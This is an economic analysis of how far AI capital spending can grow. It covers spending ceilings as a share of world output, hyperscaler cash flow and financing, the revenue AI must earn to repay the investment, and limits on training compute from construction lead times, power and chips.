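Long-range AI forecasts also need a ceiling on spending, because their models would otherwise let it grow without limit. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She then forecast when developers could obtain that much compute. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and willingness to spend as the three things her forecast depended on.

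Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every 2.5 years until it reached 1 percent of US GDP, and would then grow by 3 percent a year, in line with the economy. She based the cap on what countries had spent on earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. At the time, 1 percent of US GDP was about $200 billion, or 0.25 percent of gross world product. The cap is more generous than it looks because it applies to a single training run, while the whole Manhattan Project never took more than about 0.4 percent of GDP in a year.

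In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, modelled the transition from AI that can automate 20 percent of cognitive work to AI that can automate all of it. He assumed that spending on the largest training run would not exceed about 1 percent of gross world product, four times Cotra's limit.

His full *Takeoff speeds report* derives this number by assuming that the world spends at most 10 percent of its output on compute each year, and that the largest training run uses at most 10 percent of the world's compute, for instance 30 percent of all chips for four months. Davidson considers even that much concentration somewhat aggressive. The report twice gives the spending limit as 30 percent, apparently a leftover from an earlier version, but only 10 percent produces the 1 percent in his summary.

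Davidson starts from wages, which make up about 60 percent of GDP. He argues that if AI does the work human brains do now, the world might spend a similar share of its output on renting chips to run it. He lowers this estimate to 10 percent because AI systems have other costs, and because compute may earn a smaller share than workers do today if physical inputs such as machines limit production.

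This is a reasonable way to set a ceiling for a world with highly capable AI, but the cut from 60 to 10 percent is a guess, and Davidson calls the numbers in this part of his report wild guesses. His results depend little on the ceiling, because in his model AI can usually do practically all cognitive work before spending reaches 10 percent.

His 10 percent is the rent that users pay, which has to cover electricity, staff and the owner's profit as well as new chips. In a mature industry, capex would therefore be lower than this rent.

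Cotra's ceiling for the largest run is 0.25 percent of gross world product. If that run can use only a tenth of the world's compute, as Davidson assumes, total spending would be at least 2.5 percent. The roughly comparable figure in Davidson's model is about 10 percent.

Until AI spending reaches his ceiling, Davidson expects chip supply to limit its growth more than willingness to pay does. He looked at chipmakers' revenue, the two to five years it takes to build a factory, and munitions production in the Second World War, which grew by 22 to 57 percent a year in most of the countries he examined. From this he guessed that the world could expand chip production by about 25 percent a year, and said that growth above roughly 50 percent would surprise him.

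The faster growth of hyperscaler capex doesn't refute his estimate, because the estimate covers growth in the number of chips and leaves out rising prices. Capex can also grow faster when AI chips take factory capacity from other products. But if prices rise because factories can't keep up, AI spending can reach a higher share of output without a proportional increase in compute.

### Three ceilings for total AI capex

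Shares of 2, 5 and 10 percent of gross world product cover most of the range that the precedents and models support, though none of these methods gives a single ceiling. The table converts each share to dollars using today's gross world product of roughly $120 trillion. It assumes that world investment of all kinds is a quarter of output, as in Martens's projections for 2030.

| Ceiling | AI capex per year | Share of all world investment | Share of US GDP if the United States paid alone |
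|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.4 trillion | 8% | About 8% |
| 5% | $6 trillion | 20% | About 19% |
| 10% | $12 trillion | 40% | About 38% |

Davidson estimates that automating 20 percent of cognitive work would add roughly 10 percent to world output, because about half of output pays for human labour. If AI companies and their suppliers captured half of that gain, as Martens assumed for digital companies, their income would be 5 percent of output, and capex could not stay above that level for long without outside money. By the same arithmetic, sustaining capex at a 2 percent ceiling would require automating about 8 percent of cognitive work, and a 10 percent ceiling would require about 40 percent. These are minimum values, because the income also has to cover electricity, staff and profit.

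For spending to level off at 2 percent, investors would have to decide within the next few years that building more data centres is no longer profitable. AI could still be a very large industry, taking a larger share of world output than telecoms investment took of US output in 2000. But in this scenario it would mostly help people with their work, and governments would not step in when private investors held back. Spending could also level off below 2 percent. In the forecasts Slok uses, hyperscaler capex levels off at less than 1 percent of gross world product.

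AI spending could reach a ceiling of 5 percent of world output only if AI took over a substantial part of paid work in most large economies, since US customers and investors could hardly support that much spending alone. The world would also have to devote a fifth of its investment to AI every year, either by saving more or by building fewer homes, factories and roads. Britain spent a similar share of its output on railways during its peacetime railway boom, but there is no precedent for the whole world doing so, or for sustaining such spending on equipment that needs replacing every few years.

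For AI spending to reach 10 percent of gross world product, AI would have to replace human labour on the scale Davidson has in mind, so that money now spent on wages went to compute instead. If AI can do that, 10 percent may not be the limit. In GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, even larger investments are worthwhile. Governments could also push spending to 10 percent without waiting for a return if they gave AI the priority they gave the Second World War. If the United States funded that alone, it would spend about the same share of its GDP as it did on the war at its peak. Chip factories would also have to expand fast enough to turn the money into compute.

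## Can company cash flow, borrowing and AI revenue pay for it?

For years the largest technology companies paid for their data centres mostly with cash from their existing businesses, such as advertising, software and online shopping. In 2026 their capital spending exceeded that cash. Further growth in spending depends on lenders and shareholders, and eventually on what customers pay for AI.

### Capex has overtaken operating cash flow

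Operating cash flow is the cash a company has left from its sales after paying its running costs, but before buying equipment and buildings. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together generated a record $542.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 29 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). Their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion, or 103 percent of operating cash flow, up from about 66 percent a year earlier. This was the first time their spending exceeded their cash flow in data going back to 2011.

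The gap between spending and operating cash flow varies widely between companies. In the third quarter, Amazon spent $75.9 billion while its operations generated $42.4 billion, but Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over, Finance.ua reports. Alphabet's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) was minus $9.1 billion. Part of that shortfall was temporary. Fitzgerald quotes the company as blaming a European Commission fine and the cost of stocking its own AI chips for sale, as well as capex.

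The five companies have already made the easiest saving by cutting share buybacks 83 percent, to $13.6 billion. They paid another $37 billion in dividends. Cancelling both would free only about $51 billion, enough for a one-time 9 percent increase in their capex.

Fitzgerald finds that the four largest companies still had $62 billion in free cash flow over the past twelve months, down 70 percent from a year earlier. His total leaves out Oracle and includes the last quarter of 2025, when spending was lower.

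### How fast do the banks expect capex to grow?

How much outside money the companies need depends on how fast their capex grows. In September, Goldman Sachs forecast that capex at the same five companies would grow by nearly 100 percent in 2026, 54 percent in 2027 and 12 percent in 2028, when it would reach $1.4 trillion. IT之家's *高盛：美国五大云巨头每年 AI 收入 3000 亿美元，才可盈亏平衡* (2026) reports these figures, citing Bloomberg, and Al Bayan (2026) gives the same growth rates.

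Goldman Sachs published broader estimates in August, covering all AI investment worldwide. It projects that this investment will be 0.9 percent of world GDP in 2026, 1.3 percent in 2027 and 1.4 percent in 2028. On these estimates, the share would almost stop rising within two years, while still below even a 2 percent ceiling.

According to ANI (2026), UBS expects AI capex at major technology companies to pass $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, and thinks growth could peak that year. Its 2026 figure is well below the companies' guidance, so it probably excludes non-AI spending. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) projects that the five companies' spending will grow from $768 billion in 2026 to nearly $1.6 trillion in 2030, an average of 20 percent a year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows a flatter analysts' consensus, with spending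 staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030.

| Forecast | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, September | Capex of five companies | $800 billion | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion in 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs, August | All AI investment, share of world GDP | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% in 2028 |
| UBS, October | AI capex of major technology companies | Over $600 billion | Over $1 trillion | Growth may peak in 2027 |
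| AllianceBernstein, June | Capex of five companies | $768 billion | Not stated | Nearly $1.6 trillion in 2030 |
| Vanguard, consensus | Hyperscaler capex | $777 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion in 2030 |

Goldman's newest forecast, from 11 November, uses a different measure, AI-related hardware and intellectual property. CNA's *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) reports that this spending should exceed an annualised $900 billion at the end of 2026 and reach $1.4 trillion at the end of 2027. The rise of up to 56 percent is similar to the September forecast for 2027.

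Recent forecasts of hyperscalers' capital spending have mostly been too low. After the third-quarter results of 2025, analysts expected them to spend $527 billion in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs. By December, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) forecast more than $600 billion. The companies are now on track to spend about $800 billion. The consensus forecast for 2027 was $920 billion in June 2026, according to 龙's *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元* (2026), and had risen to $1.1 trillion by September.

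AllianceBernstein suggested in June that growth had already peaked, at 85 percent in 2024. In Vanguard's figures, growth instead rises from 56 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2025 and 87 percent in 2026. Forecasters keep expecting a sharp slowdown in a year or two, but so far it has not arrived.

Goldman's method may also build in a slowdown. For its main June forecast, the bank assumed that AI infrastructure investment would reach 2 to 3 percent of GDP, as investment in railways and cars once did. Because the forecast is partly based on these precedents, it isn't independent evidence for a ceiling. A separate baseline in Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* (2026) starts from forecasts of Nvidia's sales and adds the matching data centres and power supply. In this baseline, AI capex rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1,636 billion in 2031, but grows by only 4 percent in the final year. That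 slowdown may come from Goldman's assumption that compute spending grows by 5 percent once the sales forecasts run out, since compute spending grows by exactly that much in 2031.

This record suggests that the 12 percent growth figure for 2028 is more likely to be too low than too high. The earlier misses are only a partial guide, though, because companies at the time could raise their spending without outside funding.

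### The gap through 2028

In September an analyst at a London research firm projected that the four largest hyperscalers would spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate in cash (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). That total looks far too low, because the companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 alone, which would leave only about $535 billion a year for 2027 and 2028. Goldman expected four companies to spend more than $5 trillion by the end of the decade (investingLive, 2026, *AI infrastructure spend on track to rival world's largest economies, Goldman says*).

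The $600 billion gap is still plausible. Goldman's September forecast has five companies spending a total of $3.4 trillion in 2026–28. Their operating cash flow should be around $720 billion in 2026. If it keeps growing 29 percent a year, they will generate about $2.9 trillion over the three years, leaving a gap of roughly $0.5 trillion. If it grows only 20 percent a year, the gap is almost $0.8 trillion.

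The companies can probably borrow $600 billion. At 5 percent interest, that debt would cost $30 billion a year, about 4 percent of their current operating cash flow.

Continued capex growth of 70 percent a year would be much harder to finance. With cash flow growing 29 percent a year, the ratio of capex to cash flow would rise by a factor of 1.7/1.29, or 1.32, each year, and capex would reach about twice cash flow after ln 2 / ln 1.32, or 2.5 years. By then the five companies would be spending about $2.8 trillion a year, roughly 2 percent of gross world product, and would need $1.4 trillion a year in outside financing.

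### Bonds, private credit and new shares

Bonds have been the main source of outside money so far. The five companies issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider relatively safe, in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Goldman expects them to borrow another $400 billion in 2027. That would more than cover the $163 billion cash shortfall Bank of America forecasts for that year, but it is less than a third of the $1.4 trillion a year that unchanged growth would eventually require.

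Investor demand for these companies' bonds has also weakened, according to UBS, and AllianceBernstein expects that their own cash may no longer be enough after 2027. UBS says investors expect free cash flow to turn positive again in 2028. But the rating agency S&P expects cash flow at a group of six companies that includes SpaceX to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, as 央广网's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) reports.

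Private credit consists of loans that investment funds negotiate directly with a borrower. Aldasoro and colleagues found that these loans to AI-related companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8 percent of all private credit, and estimated that they could reach $300–600 billion by 2030. Even the top of that range would add only about $80 billion a year, a tenth of what the five companies are spending in 2026. The estimate may be low, because the researchers assumed that yearly US data-centre spending would rise by $100–225 billion over five years, and hyperscalers' worldwide capital spending rose by more than that in 2026 alone. But private credit funds manage only about $2.2 trillion across all borrowers.

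Some borrowing does not appear as the technology company's debt. Meta is paying for 20 percent of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the buildings from 2028 and 2029. SpaceX has agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Aldasoro and colleagues warn that some of these arrangements may hide how much a company owes. Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capex for 2026, plus $152 billion of leases that haven't started and other obligations. Contracts like these make it harder to cut spending quickly if revenue falls short.

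Companies can also sell shares. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues thought this might be neither timely nor cheap, because AI share prices were volatile and new shares dilute existing owners. But companies have since sold shares on a record scale. Alphabet has raised $85 billion, SpaceX raised $86 billion when it listed in June, and Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion. Anthropic's listing could raise as much as $100 billion, Hindustan Times reports. The chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are backing Meta's sale. If they buy shares, some of their money will come back to them as chip orders.

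The four sales add up to about $366 billion, though not all of that money has arrived. Companies can't repeat sales of this size every year without shareholders' support, which weakened in October. Alphabet's shares fell about 13 percent after its results, and *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, was set to lose more than $2 trillion in value that month. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week.

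### The revenue that a constant share requires

Loans and share sales can pay for data centres before the revenue arrives, but investors expect to get their money back with a profit. A short calculation gives an estimate of the revenue this requires.

Suppose companies spend a share *s* of output on AI equipment every year, and each purchase lasts *L* years and loses value evenly. After *L* years of this, the yearly loss in value equals yearly capex, *s*. The companies then own *L* years of purchases that have on average lost half their value, so the equipment is worth *sL*/2. If investors want a yearly return *r* on it, they must receive *rsL*/2. The companies have to earn both amounts after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. If a fraction *m* of revenue remains after those costs, the required revenue, as a share of output, is:

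**R = s(1 + rL/2) / m**

With equipment that lasts five years, a 10 percent return and a 50 percent margin, R = *s* × 1.25 / 0.5 = 2.5*s*. Capex at 1 percent of world output therefore requires revenue of 2.5 percent of output, or about $3 trillion a year at today's output, which is twice what the world spends on software. Capex at 5 percent requires revenue of 12.5 percent, or $15 trillion.

The margin matters most, as this table of required revenue per dollar of yearly capex shows. All entries assume a 10 percent return.

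| Equipment life | Margin 30% | Margin 50% | Margin 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.80 | $2.30 | $1.60 |
| 5 years | $4.20 | $2.50 | $1.80 |
| 10 years | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.10 |

Longer-lasting equipment needs more revenue in this table because capex is fixed, so companies whose equipment lasts longer own more of it and owe investors a return on all of it. If the amount of equipment were fixed instead, a longer life would lower the required revenue, because companies would replace less each year.

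Alphabet writes off its servers over six years and its data centres over seven to 40. Assuming 20 years for the data centres and the company's recent split of 65 percent servers and 35 percent data centres, the required revenue at a 50 percent margin is about 3.1 times capex.

These multiples also lower the earlier estimate that automating 20 percent of cognitive work could support capex at 5 percent of output. If each dollar of capex requires 2.5 dollars of revenue, that much automation supports capex at only 2 percent of output. Capex at 5 percent would require automating about half of all cognitive work.

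### Why the shortfall shows up late

The formula leaves out growth. If output and capex both grow 5 percent a year, the requirement falls from 2.5 to 2.2 times capex, because more of the equipment is new.

The difference is much larger in a boom. If capex has been growing 70 percent a year, companies bought most of their equipment recently, so its yearly loss in value is only about 35 percent of current capex. Revenue of about 0.95 times capex is then enough to cover that loss and give investors their 10 percent return. Once capex stops growing, the revenue needed rises to 2.5 times capex within five years.

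The installed equipment also nearly triples over those five years, so each dollar of it doesn't have to earn more. But customers have to buy nearly three times as much computing, at prices high enough to keep earnings per dollar of equipment from falling. Good profits during the boom are therefore weak evidence that companies could sustain the same capex afterwards.

Accounting choices can also make servers look less expensive than they are. With capital spending growing 70 percent a year, a company that writes its servers off over six years records a yearly cost of about 30 percent of its current spending on them. If the servers last only three years, the true cost is about 50 percent.

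Bain (2025) calculated that $500 billion of yearly capex requires $2 trillion of revenue, based on the ratio cloud companies had sustained. That is $4 of revenue per dollar of capex, which implies a margin of about 31 percent in the formula. Bain found that businesses would still be $800 billion short of the $2 trillion even if they moved all their own computing to the cloud and reinvested the savings from using AI. Total AI capex is now approaching twice Bain's $500 billion.

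Goldman estimated in September that the five companies need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to recover their investment, which looks much easier to achieve. The formula gives the same number for a single year's capex of $1.2 trillion with no running costs, since $1.2 trillion × (1/5 + 0.10/2) is $300 billion. Five such years in a row would require $1.5 trillion of annual revenue, or $3 trillion at a 50 percent margin. Goldman also estimates that AI users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on applications for the cloud companies to earn robust returns and the application makers to earn high margins.

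### What AI earns today

Anthropic's prospectus gives the best evidence on what users pay a frontier lab. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and $11.6 billion of it came in the second quarter. The company made its first operating profit that quarter, close to $1 billion, but had an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion came mostly from a rise in Anthropic's valuation, which increased the recorded value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

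The accounts also allow a rough check of the 50 percent margin. Subtracting the $8.95 billion compute bill from total operating costs leaves about $8 billion for staff and everything else. That is half of revenue, so the other half was available to pay for compute. The companies that rent out the chips must also pay for electricity and staff. If this takes a fifth of the rent, 40 percent of what users pay is left for the equipment, and required revenue is 3.1 times capex. However, Anthropic's margin improved quickly between the first and second quarters and may soon be higher.

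Adding Anthropic's revenue to that of its cloud suppliers would count some money twice. For every $100 that customers paid Anthropic in the first half of 2026, it spent about $55 on compute. If all of this went to cloud companies, the combined revenue would be about $155, although customers had paid only $100.

Investors' money can also look like demand. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so part of their cloud revenue may be their own investment coming back. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute bill was twice its revenue, and investors had to cover at least half of it. By the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.8 times its compute bill. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for that half-year and still holds $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised.

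Anthropic's future commitments are much larger than this. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts them at $441 billion. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) gave $518 billion before the prospectus was public, and Mowshowitz estimates roughly $800 billion. At the second quarter's pace of $46 billion a year, these totals equal between 10 and 17 years of revenue. Some payments fall due as late as 2045, so the company has time to increase its revenue, but Mowshowitz notes that its growth slowed in the third quarter.

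OpenAI has postponed its own listing to 2027 and has not had to publish a prospectus. Its president said under oath that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, but that figure does not include its income. To match Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute spending, OpenAI would need about $91 billion of revenue this year.

Anthropic and OpenAI together pay for only a small part of hyperscaler capex. Doubling Anthropic's first-half compute bill and adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $68 billion, less than a tenth of the 2026 total. Revenue from other cloud customers and the hyperscalers' own products has to cover most of the rest.

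### Is demand too strong or too weak?

Cloud sales are the best argument that the revenue will come. In the third quarter, revenue grew 39 percent at Amazon's cloud division, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google Cloud, according to 央广网. Together they took in $110 billion, or $440 billion at an annual rate, up 56 percent from a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft plan to spend about $590 billion on capex in 2026, and paying for that would take $1.5 trillion of revenue at a 50 percent margin. If capex stayed at that level and cloud revenue kept growing 56 percent a year, cloud revenue would reach $1.5 trillion in under three years. This comparison is rough, because much cloud revenue has nothing to do with AI and much of the capex serves advertising, shopping and other products.

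A shortage of computing capacity also seems to be limiting sales. UBS concludes that demand for computing has exceeded capacity "ahead of schedule". Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Amazon expects its cloud division to grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan".

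IT之家 reports that the three cloud companies have signed contracts for $1.7 trillion of future sales. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the contracts are presumably with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose ability to pay depends on revenue they have yet to earn.

The case that returns will disappoint relies more on what users gain from AI. According to the Goldman research that 龙 describes, 54 percent of companies discussed AI and productivity in their first-quarter earnings calls, but only 11 percent quantified the gain in a particular use and 2 percent quantified the effect on profits. In a survey, only 12.6 percent of people used AI every day, up 2 points from a year earlier. Workers reported that AI had raised their productivity by 2.2 percent in total, up from 1.6 percent.

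If wages are about 60 percent of GDP, a productivity gain of 2.2 percent is worth roughly 1.3 percent of output. Capex at today's share, 1 percent of output, needs revenue of 2.5 percent of output. To cover that, the reported gain would have to roughly double, and AI companies would have to capture all of it. However, self-reported productivity is a poor measure, and people also pay for AI outside work.

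Falling prices make the outcome harder to judge. OpenAI and Anthropic have been cutting what they charge per token, the small unit of text that models read and write. Lower prices reduce revenue unless usage grows faster, as it sometimes does. Uber, for example, used up its annual AI budget in one quarter. Meta says its Muse model takes a great deal of compute to run, and expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If other developers manage the same, their margins could rise well above 50 percent, or competition could force them to pass the savings on to customers.

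Lenders and shareholders have judged AI companies differently. Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds charged AI-related companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers. Share prices at the time implied exceptional future profits, so lenders may have been underestimating the risk, or shareholders overestimating the profits. Shareholders have since become more cautious. The typical AI infrastructure company traded at 32 times its expected earnings in April 2026 and about 22 times in September, according to newmoney's *Goldman Sachs* (2026). Selling new shares therefore raises less money for each dollar of expected profit.

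## When must spending growth fall towards the growth of the economy?

Cautious shareholders could slow AI spending at any time. Even if investors keep funding it, spending can outgrow the economy only until its share of output reaches a ceiling. The table shows how long it would take to get there, starting from 1 percent of gross world product in mid-2026, if world output grows 5 percent a year in current prices.

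| Spending growth per year | 2% ceiling | 5% ceiling | 10% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.4 years (late 2027) | 3.3 years (late 2029) | 4.8 years (spring 2031) |
| 1.5 times | 1.9 years (mid-2028) | 4.5 years (early 2031) | 6.5 years (late 2032) |
| 1.3 times | 3.2 years (autumn 2029) | 7.5 years (early 2034) | 10.8 years (spring 2037) |
| 1.2 times | 5.2 years (autumn 2031) | 12.1 years (mid-2038) | 17.2 years (autumn 2043) |

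The first row is close to the recent trend in hyperscaler capex, and the second is closer to the banks' forecasts for 2027. The last row uses the average growth that AllianceBernstein projects up to 2030.

Raising the ceiling from 2 to 10 percent delays the slowdown by only 3.3 years if spending grows by a factor of 1.7 a year, and by 7.5 years if it grows by a factor of 1.3. Errors in the starting share matter even less. If AI capex is really 0.8 percent of world output, the dates in the first row come less than six months later.

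### Why training runs can grow faster than spending

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, much faster than total AI spending. This is possible because a training run uses only part of one lab's compute, which is itself only part of the world's:

**training compute = world compute stock × lab's share of it × part of the lab's chips in the run × length of the run**

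Total spending determines the world's stock of chips. The other three factors can rise even if the world buys no more chips, but each has a limit.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers these estimates more tentative than its usual data, partly because nobody knows how many chips were running. Chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The equivalent of 16 million H100s was running if chips take three months to go into service, or 12 million if they take six months.

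Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at that date, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1.00 million and xAI 0.62 million. Together the five labs used 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million. DeepMind's figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because it is unclear how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

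In Epoch AI's example, the two companies quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, so their share rises from 20 to about 80 percent within five years. Their share doubles every ln 2 / ln(4/3) years, or about 2.4, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5. If the combined share of all five labs grew at the same rate, it would rise from 38 to 80 percent in 2.6 years, by the middle of 2028.

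These results are very sensitive to the growth rates. The world's compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If OpenAI and Anthropic still quadruple their capacity each year, their share of the world's total reaches 80 percent in a little over three years. If they only triple it, their share takes almost five years to double. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is only a rough guide to their compute, though, because the rental price of AI chips rose by about 30 percent in 2026.

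Both companies can afford to take compute from other users. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that their combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

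But a share of 80 percent is hard to imagine. Long contracts tie up much of the remaining compute, and Google and Meta own about a third of the world's total. They use much of that third to choose the advertisements and videos people see, which probably earns them tens of billions of dollars a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic can get no more than 40 percent, their share can double only once more, and in Epoch AI's example it reaches 40 percent in the spring of 2028.

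A lab can also devote a larger share of its compute to its largest training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development and half to serving users. If final runs again took a tenth of the compute for research and development, they used about 5 percent of the company's total that year.

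A three-month training run on 20 percent of OpenAI's chips could use 5 percent of its compute for the year. A nine-month run on 80 percent of the chips would use twelve times as much. That would leave OpenAI few chips for experiments and customers, so it is unlikely to go that far. Still, its entire fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed about 6 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, at 40 percent of theoretical speed. That is twelve times the compute of the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4.

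The last factor, the length of the training run, has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Runs longer than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile, because better algorithms and chips become available while the model is still training. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

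These estimates cover different periods, so they can be combined only roughly. The world's stock of compute grows 2.6-fold a year and OpenAI's share of it grows 1.5-fold, which together give the lab's fourfold growth in compute. Longer training runs more than explain the remaining factor of 1.25 in the growth of training compute, which suggests that the largest run has been using a shrinking share of the lab's chips. Once the lab's share of the world stock and the length of its runs stop rising, its training compute can grow only about 2.6-fold a year, unless it moves chips from other work. This slowdown could come in 2027 or 2028, while total spending is still growing as fast as before.

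### Do larger projects take too long to keep up the pace?

Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Edelman and Ho argue that long construction times will slow growth in the labs' compute. Because nobody knows what a thousandfold larger investment would earn, investors are likely to pay for a smaller increase, perhaps tenfold, and see what the resulting products earn before they pay for the next one. Each increase takes longer than the last, because larger projects need new data centres, then power plants, and eventually new chip factories. Edelman and Ho estimate the lead time at each scale, from the decision to build to the use of the finished model.

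| What the project requires | One lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

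Between the first row and the last, investment rises about ten-thousandfold and the lead time grows by four to five years, so each tenfold increase adds roughly a year. Lead times vary a lot between individual projects. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion data centre has a lead time of four to five years. Edelman and Ho also give inconsistent figures for their main estimate, with a year per tenfold increase at the start of the article and eight months near the end.

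One forecast puts the value of OpenAI's compute at a little over $15 billion, growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the forecast is that longer lead times will delay it until around 2035.

The length of this delay depends on whether each investment has to wait for the previous one. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold rise, or 1.8 tenfold increases, so the lead time grows by only 1.8 years. A company that ordered everything early enough would be delayed by about that much and have its cluster around 2032. But if spending grows 2.2 times a year, it takes between five and six yearly rounds of investment to reach $1 trillion. If each round starts only after the previous one has finished, and takes about four months longer than the previous one, the extra waiting adds up to between four and six years, close to the five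 years that Edelman and Ho give.

Edelman and Ho acknowledge several ways to shorten lead times. Better benchmarks might help investors judge what a model is worth before its release. Companies could apply for permits before they have the money, and governments could speed up projects they considered urgent. AI and robots might eventually speed up construction. Edelman and Ho think it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months, which would reduce the five-year delay to less than two years, but they are confident that lead times will slow growth to some extent.

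The slowdown would affect a lab's total compute before it affected training. Edelman and Ho expect labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving more of their chips to training. With total compute growing 2.2-fold a year, training's share would have to rise twofold to fivefold over that period.

The slowdown has not appeared in the 2026 figures. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho calculated from its spending in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI finds that the record size for an AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The largest known site in mid-2026, built by Amazon for Anthropic in Indiana, had cost $35 billion, which already puts it among the projects that Edelman and Ho expected to take two to three years.

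Companies are also making new commitments before they know what the previous ones will earn. Anthropic signed $517 billion of compute deals in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Edelman and Ho's five-year delay comes from investors waiting for results, but at least in 2026, investors did not wait in this way.

Their lead times could still be right. Many of the data centres that opened in 2026 presumably result from decisions made one to three years earlier, and no lab is yet large enough to need new chip factories of its own. But their starting value for OpenAI may be too low, because it is close to the company's annual spending on compute, and OpenAI rents its chips rather than buying them. At the Indiana site's cost of about $32 billion per gigawatt, the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would be worth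 about $60 billion. If lead times did not lengthen, growth of 2.2 times a year would raise that to $1 trillion by mid-2029.

### Would power or chips run out first?

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. This would allow a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, as large a jump from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. It concluded that such a run was feasible, but left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars needed for the chips and data centres.

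| Possible limit | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips available for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
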